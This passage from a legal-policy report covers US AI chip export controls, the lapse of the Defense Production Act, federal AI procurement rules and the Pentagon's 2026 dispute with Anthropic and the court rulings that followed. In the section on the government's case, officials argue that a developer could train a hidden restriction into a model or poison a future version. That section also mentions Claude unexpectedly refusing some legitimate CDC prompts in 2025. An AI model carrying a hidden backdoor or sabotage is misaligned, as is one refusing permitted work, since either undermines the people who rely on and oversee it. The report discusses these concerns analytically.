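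Microsoft asked the new administration to keep the rule's security standards but drop its numerical limits for the middle group of countries. Anthropic supported the rule but thought its allowance for small orders was too generous, because smugglers could use it. The argument that buyers would turn to China depended on Chinese companies making enough good chips, and in early 2025 they were struggling to supply their own market. The argument was stronger for the long term, when countries treated as second-class customers might have another supplier.

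### Eighteen months of rescission

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most of its duties were due to apply, and had told its enforcement staff to ignore it. The department called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic," according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, and promised a simpler one.

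BIS announced in a press release that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, but a press release can't remove a regulation from the books. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) observed that no notice had appeared in the Federal Register, so the rule's text remained unchanged. A month after the announcement, Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) quoted Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, who said she would advise companies "to comply with the rules as they are published."

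That November, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act required Commerce to send it to Congress before it took effect. Commerce replied that it had only begun a rescission and told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion.

GAO accepted half of this in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 2026). It found that the rescission was only a plan, so Congress had nothing to review yet. But the decision not to enforce was a rule, because it was final, applied to every exporter and changed what exporters had to do in practice. GAO contrasted it with a 12-month grace period for student-loan borrowers, during which the government held off on penalties but borrowers still owed payments and interest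 kept accruing. It also cited Commerce's own statement that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace."

The decision did not require BIS to enforce the rule. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, warned that the rule was still legally in effect and that the government has five years to bring cases over export violations. A later administration could in theory pursue companies for exports they made while BIS was not enforcing it, though Pillsbury thought the companies could argue that they had relied on the press release.

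The announcement also cast doubt on an older control. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies, even when those companies were outside China. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations, so exporters began asking whether it had lapsed with the rest of the rule (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS did not confirm that the requirement was still fully in force until May 31, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

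The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule had been on the books for 22 months, and BIS confirmed that it had "never been enforced." BIS deleted the entry for model weights but kept a few parts of the rule, including a license exception for chip manufacturing and worldwide jurisdiction over certain chips made abroad with American technology.

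Commerce had already had a chance to use that entry in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving foreigners access to two models, but it relied on other provisions. The entry was still in the regulations then, although the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as already gone. Using it would have meant reviving a Biden rule the administration had publicly disowned, and the entry covered transfers of weights more clearly than it covered access to a model.

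### Licenses with a price

Commerce did not issue the promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule. In February 2026 it sent the White House a draft that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, but it withdrew the draft on March 13, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The draft had tiers based on how much computing power a buyer planned to install, with easier treatment for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. It was closer to the Diffusion Rule than the administration's criticism of that rule would suggest.

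In the meantime, officials decided large exports case by case. In November 2025, Commerce approved the sale of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. It attached security and reporting requirements but described them only in general terms. Commerce was therefore still using licenses to set security standards after it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, but in individual deals rather than through a published rule that applied to everyone.

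The government also sought payment for some licenses. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. That August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from Chinese sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip, and the government agreed to license the sales. Trump told reporters that he had first asked for 20 percent.

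The arrangement had two legal problems. The Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, and the Supreme Court has enforced this ban strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it unanimously struck down a harbor charge on exports because the charge depended on the value of the cargo rather than the exporter's use of the harbor. A share of revenue looks similar because it also depends on the value of the goods. The Export Control Reform Act also bars the department from charging a fee for submitting, processing or considering a license application.

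The best defense of the payments is that the companies agreed to them, so they were not a tax. This isn't very convincing if the companies could not have got the licenses otherwise. The companies had the clearest standing to sue, but they had little reason to, since keeping 85 percent of the revenue was better than getting none. The White House said in August that Commerce was still working out the legality and mechanics, and Nvidia later told investors that the government had not issued a regulation requiring the payments. No court appears to have ruled on the payments.

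Another objection, on policy grounds, is that paying the Treasury doesn't make a chip any less dangerous in Chinese hands, and that an exporter shouldn't need to pay if the chip isn't dangerous.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200, this time with 25 percent going to the government. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. The conditions included testing by an independent laboratory in the United States. Trump also put a 25 percent tariff on such chips under a 1962 trade law. Taiwanese factories make the chips, so those bound for China would first have to enter the United States for testing, and the government could collect its share as an import tax, which the Constitution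 allows. An opponent could still argue that this was in effect an export tax, but that case would be harder to win than one against the August deal.

### Chips for rent

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them in other countries. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). With the Diffusion Rule about to end, the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025) concluded that no export control would restrict cloud services, even for developing AI in China. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) calls this a loophole and cites Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of renting American chips to Chinese customers.

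The November 2026 rule that repealed the Diffusion Rule also dealt with this problem by requiring a license to send advanced chips to any data center that the exporter knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million points of processing performance, added up across facilities that work together as one. BIS did not declare cloud computing itself an export.

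That is equivalent to about 758 H100s. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, they would need more than 10 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power for research, but not enough to train a frontier model from scratch. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

A data center that already has Chinese customers above the threshold must get a license within 90 days or "face future export restrictions." The threat works like the Diffusion Rule's security conditions, because an operator that wants the next generation of chips has to accept American terms for the ones it already has. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable."

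BIS also began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk that buyers would pass the chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The administration had scrapped the worldwide country groups, but this rule created a shorter list of suspect countries and its own preference for American cloud firms. The rule took effect on publication, with comments due by January 19, 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) includes the unusual admission that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

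### Why the 2022 controls lasted longer

The same bureau issued the October 2022 chip controls under the same statute, and they also took effect before the public could comment. Their core was still in force four years later. BIS tightened them in 2023, keeping the China-wide license requirement and adding more chips and countries, as described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). The Trump administration loosened them for the H200 and then extended them to rented chips.

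The usual explanation is that both parties want to keep advanced technology from China, while the Diffusion Rule also restricted friendly countries. That probably explains most of the difference, but even a rule aimed at China can be suspended. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them, which affected many Chinese businesses. Six weeks later, during a trade truce with Beijing, BIS suspended the change for a year in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025).

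Timing also made a large difference. The Biden administration had more than two years to enforce the 2022 controls and fix their thresholds, and by the time it left, Nvidia was designing chips to stay within them. A new president who dropped those controls would have been responsible for a sudden flow of the best American chips to China. The Diffusion Rule came out only a week before the change of president, and almost nobody had needed to comply with it yet. The new administration could abandon it with a press release, and exporters could carry on as before.

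## The end of the training reports and the lapses of the Defense Production Act, 2025 and 2026

The training-report requirement ended much faster than the AI Diffusion Rule did. President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office, in an order that also revoked dozens of Biden's other orders. Executive Order 14110 had been in force for less than 15 months. Trump didn't have to give notice, take comments or give reasons for revoking it. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal.

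If Trump had left the order alone, the reports would have run into a different problem that autumn, when the power behind them expired.

### One signature

The revocation ended the instructions for the Commerce Department to collect reports on training runs and computing clusters and to update the thresholds. It did not formally withdraw BIS's proposed rule, but proposed rules aren't binding, so the administration could leave it unfinished. Trump also told agencies that day not to issue new rules until one of his appointees had reviewed them.

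A final rule would have been harder to remove. It would have rested on section 705 of the DPA as well as on Biden's order, so it would have remained in effect after the order was revoked, and BIS would have had to take public comments before repealing it. But officials could have announced in the meantime that they weren't enforcing the rule, as they later did with the Diffusion Rule. Finishing the rule in 2024 would probably have kept the requirement legally in effect for some months longer without producing many more reports.

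On January 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which set a policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. It required three White House advisers, working with agency heads, to review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. If they couldn't do so immediately, they were to grant whatever exemptions the law allowed until they could.

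Neither order mentioned the answers BIS had already collected. BIS presumably still has them, because federal law restricts the destruction of government records, but the public record doesn't show what officials did with them after the change of president.

Revocation also didn't excuse a company that had ignored the January 2024 survey. Under section 706 of the DPA, as printed in the U.S. Code, the end of an order does not prevent prosecution for an offense committed while it was in force. There is no sign that prosecutors considered bringing such a case.

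### What outlasted the order

Trump revoked Biden's instruction to use section 705 on AI developers, but he left in place the 2012 order that delegates the DPA's powers to the Commerce Department and other agencies. BIS could therefore send AI companies another mandatory survey without a new executive order. BIS still surveys other industries. In November 2026, it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing organizations on the obstacles to using 3D printing for defense, according to Newsroom America, a news site. BIS does not appear to have announced another survey of AI developers, for policy rather than legal reasons.

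Some of the order's effects inside government survived because they had other support. Executive Order 14179 gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise Biden's guidance on how agencies use and buy AI. The replacements, issued in April 2025, kept the chief AI officers that Biden had required agencies to appoint. They also kept the yearly lists of each agency's AI systems, which Congress had required in a 2022 law. The government's agreements to test models from two leading developers also survived because they depended on the companies' consent, not on the order.

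The largest developers also kept publishing safety policies and test results for their main models, which the public could read, unlike the confidential training reports. But companies choose what to publish and when, and they rarely announce a training run six months ahead or describe how they guard their model weights. When the reports ended, the government mainly lost advance notice and the right to insist on answers.

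### What the sunset clause ends

The DPA's sunset clause is section 717, which the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* sets out. When the expiry date arrives, the clause ends Title III and nearly all of Titles I and VII. Only four sections outlive it:

- Section 104, which stops the president from using the act to control wages or prices without Congress's permission.
- Section 707, which protects companies from liability for complying with DPA orders.
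- Section 708, which lets companies make government-approved voluntary agreements with some protection from antitrust law.
- Section 721, the basis for reviewing foreign takeovers.

Section 705 isn't on the list, so the power to demand information expires with the rest. During a lapse, AI companies could in principle still make an approved agreement to share safety information with each other, but officials would have trouble compelling them to report.

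Congress has often moved the Defense Production Act's expiry date in the past two years. The dates in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) and from accounts of the September 2026 stopgap law.

| Law | Signed | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Defense authorization act for 2019 | August 13, 2018 | September 30, 2025 |
| Stopgap funding law | November 12, 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
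| Defense authorization act for 2026 | December 18, 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Stopgap funding law | September 2, 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

The gap between the first two rows is the lapse, which began when the act expired at the end of September 2025. Congress revived the act six weeks later in the law that ended that autumn's government shutdown. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) pointed out that a bill to extend the act by a year with no other changes, S. 1452, was already available.

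The lapse did limited damage to military purchasing. Ramish, Prince and Amorosi (2025) explained in a law-firm note, *Defense Production Act Lapse*, that companies still had to honor priority orders they had already accepted, because the sunset clause preserves existing contracts. Agencies couldn't sign new contracts with priority ratings, but they could arguably place new orders under contracts that were already rated.

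The latest extension of the DPA is a single sentence in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft of the stopgap bill. Smith (2026) reported in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* that the Senate passed the bill 90–6 and the House 370–48. *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* (2026), a summary by the trade association ASA, confirms that the version the House approved still included the DPA extension.

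As of December 5, 2026, six days before the deadline, Congress did not appear to have extended the act again. Another stopgap could include an extension, as could the annual defense authorization bill, which did so in 2018 and 2025.

### A report due on October 15

If Biden's order had stayed in force and BIS had finished its rule as proposed, companies would have owed a quarterly report on October 15, 2025, two weeks into the lapse. BIS's power to require that report would have depended on how a conflict within the act was resolved.

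The government would have pointed to the wording in section 705 that keeps the section in force for two years after the act ends. If the section expired with the rest of the act, that wording would have no effect, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute useless.

A company would have pointed to the sunset clause, which Congress rewrote in 2009 and which lists its exceptions by section number. The amendment history also helps the company. In 2003, Congress expanded section 705 to mention industry studies and, in the same law, added section 707 but not section 705 to the exceptions.

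The company's reading seems stronger. Even if the two-year extension had worked, the information would have had to help officials enforce or administer the act. With most of the act expired, little would have been left to administer besides old contracts and loans. Two extra years make sense for checking whether a supplier filled a wartime order honestly, but they are a poor basis for asking a company about a model it plans to train.

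The sunset clause's protection for existing commitments probably wouldn't have helped BIS either. It covers a contract, guarantee or "other obligation entered into" before the act expires, and a company doesn't enter into a reporting duty that the government imposes on it.

So a company that skipped the October report would have had a good defense against prosecution, and Congress couldn't have removed that defense by backdating the renewal. BIS could have demanded the missing information once the act was back in force on November 12. The delay would have mattered for only a few training runs. The proposed rule made companies report their plans six months ahead, so the July report would already have covered every run a company then expected to start before mid-January, leaving out only those it decided on later. But some of those later runs could have been well under way by November 12. In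 the earlier example, 50,000 H100 chips took about 58 days to reach the reporting threshold, so a run that began on October 1 would have been about three-quarters of the way there when the act came back.

The DPA's ban on disclosing companies' answers is part of section 705, so on its face the ban expired too, both for the real answers from 2024 and for the hypothetical ones from 2025. Another federal law makes it a crime for officials to leak trade secrets, which protects much of the same information. But a company's lawyers might still have advised it not to send BIS its security plans until Congress had acted.

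An administration determined to get the reports might have tried a near-copy of section 705 in the laws that govern the armed forces. That provision, *Data collection authority of President*, also lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," and it appears to have no expiry date. But the president can use it only to carry out certain chapters of military law, so the government would have had to connect an AI company's training plans to one of them. There is no public sign that anyone has tried.

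### More than fifty renewals

The history of the sunset clause suggests that it is less dangerous than these events make it look. Neenan and Nicastro counted 53 renewals, and the three extensions since 2023 should bring the total to at least 56, or about one every 16 months.

Some extensions of the act were very short. In the autumn of 1990, according to the U.S. Code, Congress extended it by five days and then by another 15. The act then lapsed until the following summer.

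Congress has good reasons to keep renewing the act. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the Defense Department's 2027 budget request included about $30.4 billion for DPA spending, much of it for chemicals, minerals and missiles. The Trump administration has also used the act for energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $425 million for coal-fired power plants. Democrats had used the act for clean energy, over some Republicans' objections. Members of both parties object to the other party's uses of the act but still vote to renew it.

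A reporting duty based on the DPA would benefit from that support, since Congress is unlikely to let the Pentagon's priority orders lapse just to end AI reporting. On this evidence, the sunset clause would have occasionally interrupted the training reports but probably would not have ended them. The executive order was a much weaker basis for the reports, because the members of Congress who keep renewing the DPA had no say in whether Trump kept Biden's use of it.

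### A bill that would rewrite section 705

Congress could also change the act when renewing it, which may be the larger long-term risk for anyone hoping to revive the reports. Representative Warren Davidson, a Republican, introduced the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688) in February 2026 with sponsors from both parties. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 on April 15. The bill would extend the Defense Production Act by five years, to September 30, 2031, and section 705 would still expire with the rest of the act.

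The bill would limit when the president can use Title I to put government orders first. He now has to find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Under the bill he could use the power only to address a national emergency he has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could restrict presidents, though it may not restrict them much, because a president can declare a national emergency alone. He would at least have to name one publicly. The Pentagon would have needed such a declaration to carry out its threat that February to use Title I against Anthropic. The bill would also stop the government from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for more than a year, with one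 possible extension of up to 180 days. That would rule out long-term chip rationing of the kind Bullock and colleagues imagined.

Section 705 now covers information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the Defense Production Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would delete "or appropriate, in his discretion," and limit industry studies to "essential" information. The Congressional Research Service does not mention the deletion, but it does mention that the bill would raise the maximum fine for refusing to answer from $10,000 to $100,000 and stop the government from using the section to collect sensitive personal information.

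Those words were among the government's best arguments for the training reports, because such language still gives officials some flexibility after *Loper Bright*. Without it, a court could ask whether the government needed a company's red-team results to run the DPA, since it had run the act for more than 70 years without such results. A court would probably still allow a survey of suppliers, but probably not an open-ended request for "other information" about a model's safety.

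Other parts of the bill would help a future reporting program. It would add public health emergency preparedness to the definition of national defense, giving officials a more direct reason to ask whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It would apparently bring DPA regulations back under the ordinary public-comment rules, which would improve their legitimacy with little extra work, since the act already requires something similar. It would also send every lawsuit against a DPA action to the federal appeals court in Washington, so a company could get a ruling that applies nationwide without first going through a trial court.

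The bill would create a Subcommittee on Emerging Technology to study how AI and other technologies affect national defense and how agencies and industries could use them to work more efficiently. The Congressional Research Service's description of the bill includes no reporting requirement for AI developers. None of the other DPA bills it lists from this Congress deals with section 705 or AI. Those bills would protect fossil-fuel projects from being refused funding, add housing to the definition of national defense, or give the act's coordinating committee more work.

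By mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill, and the September stopgap changed only the expiry date. The wording that BIS relied on in 2024 therefore remains in the statute, at least until December 11.

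## Federal purchasing and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

Federal officials can also influence AI models through purchasing. The government spends roughly $750 billion a year on contracts and writes most of the terms. A company that wants a contract has to meet those terms, and if a separate government version would cost too much, it may change the product it sells to everyone. Officials can do this without a new statute, and the company can decline the contract.

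A federal purchasing condition is likely to spread to a developer's public AI product only when keeping two versions costs more than changing both. Retraining a large model for one buyer is expensive, but changing its instructions, filters or contract terms costs much less. Anthropic has supplied the military with separate "Claude Gov" models since March 2025, under looser rules than those for its public Claude models.

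### What the government can put in a contract

The president's main authority over federal purchasing is the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets him set policies he considers necessary for an economical and efficient purchasing system. Courts require a reasonably close link between a contract condition and that goal. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, let President Carter deny large contracts to companies that ignored his wage and price guidelines. The court reasoned that lower inflation would save the government money.

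That was a generous reading, and later courts have been stricter. In 2021 President Biden required contractors' employees to get COVID-19 vaccines, arguing that healthy workers are more efficient. Several appeals courts blocked the requirement and one upheld it. Biden revoked it in 2023, before the Supreme Court could settle the matter. By the same reasoning, an agency can easily justify testing a model before using it, but would have more trouble requiring a developer to test every model it makes, including those it never sells to the government.

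The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions sets a second limit. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not require health groups to declare their opposition to prostitution in return for AIDS funding. The government could decide what its money paid for, but could not use it to control what the groups said outside the funded program. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), which involved a Kansas trash hauler who had criticized county officials, the Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing work in retaliation for their speech. Courts weigh that protection against the government's interests as a customer.

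### The budget office's memoranda

The White House budget office turned President Biden's AI policy into rules for agencies in two memoranda. M-24-10, issued in March 2024, covered how agencies use AI, and M-24-18, issued that September, covered how they buy it. President Trump's budget office replaced both with M-25-21 and M-25-22 on April 3, 2025, less than two weeks after M-24-18 began to apply to new solicitations.

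| Term | Biden's 2024 memoranda | Trump's 2025 replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use, an impact assessment, and monitoring afterward | Required for systems that affect people's safety or rights | Kept, for "high-impact" systems |
| Human oversight and a way to appeal | Required, with appeals for systems that affect rights | Kept |
| Steps to find and reduce unfair treatment of particular groups | Required for systems that affect rights | Dropped as a separate duty |
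| A chance to opt out and deal with a person | Required where practicable | Dropped |
| No training of commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent | Required in contracts | Kept |
| Protection against dependence on one vendor | Required | Kept |
| Preference for American AI | None | Added |

More of the terms survived than one would expect from the politics of the time. Those that lasted mostly protect the government as a buyer, since any administration wants to know that a system works and that a vendor isn't exploiting its data. The government mainly dropped terms that protected the public from its own systems. Both sets of memoranda excluded national security systems, so neither covered the military uses that later caused the most trouble.

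### The order against "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking," a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality," developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, and the order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models should not favor. A vendor that broke these terms and failed to fix the problem could have to pay for removing its model.

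This went beyond dropping Biden's checks for unfair treatment. A developer that had adjusted a model to reduce bias against some group, partly to satisfy customers like the government, now had to worry that an official would call the adjustment ideological.

The order applied only to models that agencies buy, and in it Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private marketplace. This limit makes the order easier to defend legally, because a customer can choose what kind of answers to pay for. A developer that offers the same model to all its customers could still argue that the order influences speech well outside the contract.

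The budget office's guidance, M-26-04 of December 2025, was milder than the order's title suggested. It asked agencies to get four things from vendors: an acceptable-use policy setting out what customers may not do with a model, documents describing the model, instructions for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. It set no numerical test of neutrality, and vendors could largely comply through disclosure. Most of these requirements could have appeared in one of Biden's memoranda. Acceptable-use policies soon became the center of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

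### "Any lawful use"

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

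That fall the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

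On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but told it to accept the Pentagon's terms by 5:00 p.m. on February 27. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its restrictions.

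Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth followed with a post accusing the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal." He directed the Pentagon to make the designation and barred its contractors, suppliers and partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

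### Could Title I force the sale?

The Pentagon never carried out the first threat, so no court has ruled on it. Title I of the DPA, which gives government orders priority, was in force that February. It lets the president require "acceptance and performance" of defense contracts by anyone he finds capable of performing them. Willful refusal is a crime, but the title contains little about whose terms apply when the seller and the government disagree.

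The answer probably depends on what the Pentagon would have ordered. It might have demanded the same Claude Gov models without the two prohibitions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found that those limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, so the company would have had to change only the contract terms. The government could have argued that Anthropic was able to supply the model because it was already doing so, and that a law written to override sellers' preferences would achieve little if sellers could attach any conditions they liked.

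Anthropic's best defense would have been the Commerce Department's regulations on priority orders, which let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment." Anthropic had always applied these two limits to the military, so they were well established. The government could have replied that the phrase covers terms like price and delivery, not how the buyer uses the product. Commerce could also have tried to change the regulation. With this version of the order, the government would have had an arguable case, though not an easy one.

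The government would have had a much weaker legal case for ordering Anthropic to retrain Claude to perform tasks it now refuses. The same regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and Baker had already found Title I ambiguous about products a company doesn't normally make. Anthropic could also have argued that making its engineers write something they objected to violated the First Amendment, a question the encryption cases left unsettled. The timing was also bad for a new use of an old law, because the Supreme Court had just rejected Trump's tariffs in *Learning Resources*.

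### Essential and dangerous

Critics thought the two threats contradicted each other. The government would have to treat Claude as necessary to the national defense to use Title I, but find that Claude endangered it to exclude Anthropic. Judge Lin made the same point in her ruling. She added that on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, had emailed Amodei that "we are very close here."

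The two threats do not quite contradict each other, because a military can depend on a supplier it distrusts. Both also served the same aim of ending Anthropic's say over how the military used Claude. They are harder to reconcile as evidence of what officials feared. If Hegseth had really worried that Anthropic would sabotage its models, forcing the company to supply them would have given it a stronger motive to do so. His order that Anthropic keep providing Claude for up to six months is weaker evidence against such a fear, because a customer may need time to replace a product it distrusts.

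### Two laws against sabotage

The Pentagon made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the use of each in a different court. Congress passed section 3252 of title 10 in 2010 because it worried that global supply chains exposed military systems to attack. Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." Section 4713 of title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader.

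| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Also includes "manipulating" a product's design or operation |
| What the Pentagon can do | Exclude a supplier from national security systems | Exclude a supplier from covered purchases |
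| Where the company can sue | Federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, September 25, 2026 |

Neither law let Hegseth bar contractors from all business with Anthropic, and the government's lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory basis for it. They argued that his post announcing the ban had no legal effect. Judge Lin disagreed, because the post plainly announced a final decision and the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by not renewing a contractor's work.

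That part of the order was a bigger threat to Anthropic than losing its own contract. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation.

### The government's case

The Pentagon started from the view that elected officials and the commanders under them decide how to use weapons, within limits set by law. A vendor that adds its own limits gets some control over those decisions without answering to voters. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction, which no commander would want to do during an attack.

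Officials also pointed to an incident after the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news blog's detailed account of the appeals ruling, reports that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. Michael took this as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

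Government lawyers made a technical argument at a hearing before Judge Lin. They called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon couldn't evaluate them like hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A developer could train a hidden restriction into the next version, and tests might miss it. A milder problem had occurred in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and there is no sign that anyone intended the refusals, but an unexpected refusal in combat could get people killed.

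Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, supported this view. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he agreed that a claim of national security can't end judicial review and that a company may criticize the government. But he thought Judge Lin gave too little weight to what the Pentagon must be able to demand from a supplier its missions depend on.

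The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers. The government argued that this would not remove Claude from products that other contractors sell to the military. That is true, but ordinary procurement rules already restrict some subcontracts with excluded companies, and Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memorandum recommending the designation.

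### The ruling in California

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. On March 26, Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's contractor ban and the section 3252 designation. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, so agencies could keep using Claude while the case continued. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers.

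On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public statements. Hegseth and Trump had attacked Anthropic's ideology and rhetoric in their posts, and Michael's memorandum cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. She also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by blacklisting the company before giving it notice and a chance to respond.

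The designation also failed under section 3252. Judge Lin read the law as aimed at covert attacks, so it didn't cover an open disagreement over contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped several safeguards. Hegseth had to determine that less intrusive measures were unavailable and tell Congress which ones he had considered, but the record contained only a statement that none were available. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic, and finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the designation.

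His four-page memorandum had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed model is static and that the company can't access it. Each new version replaces the old one only after the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested it. The government then dropped the claim about remote access and argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. It conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque model, which left distrust of the company as its only specific reason.

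Anthropic lost one broad argument, that Trump had no power at all to tell agencies to stop using its products. Judge Lin found that the company had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. A president may therefore still have considerable power to choose the government's suppliers, provided that he doesn't use it to punish speech.

### The ruling in Washington

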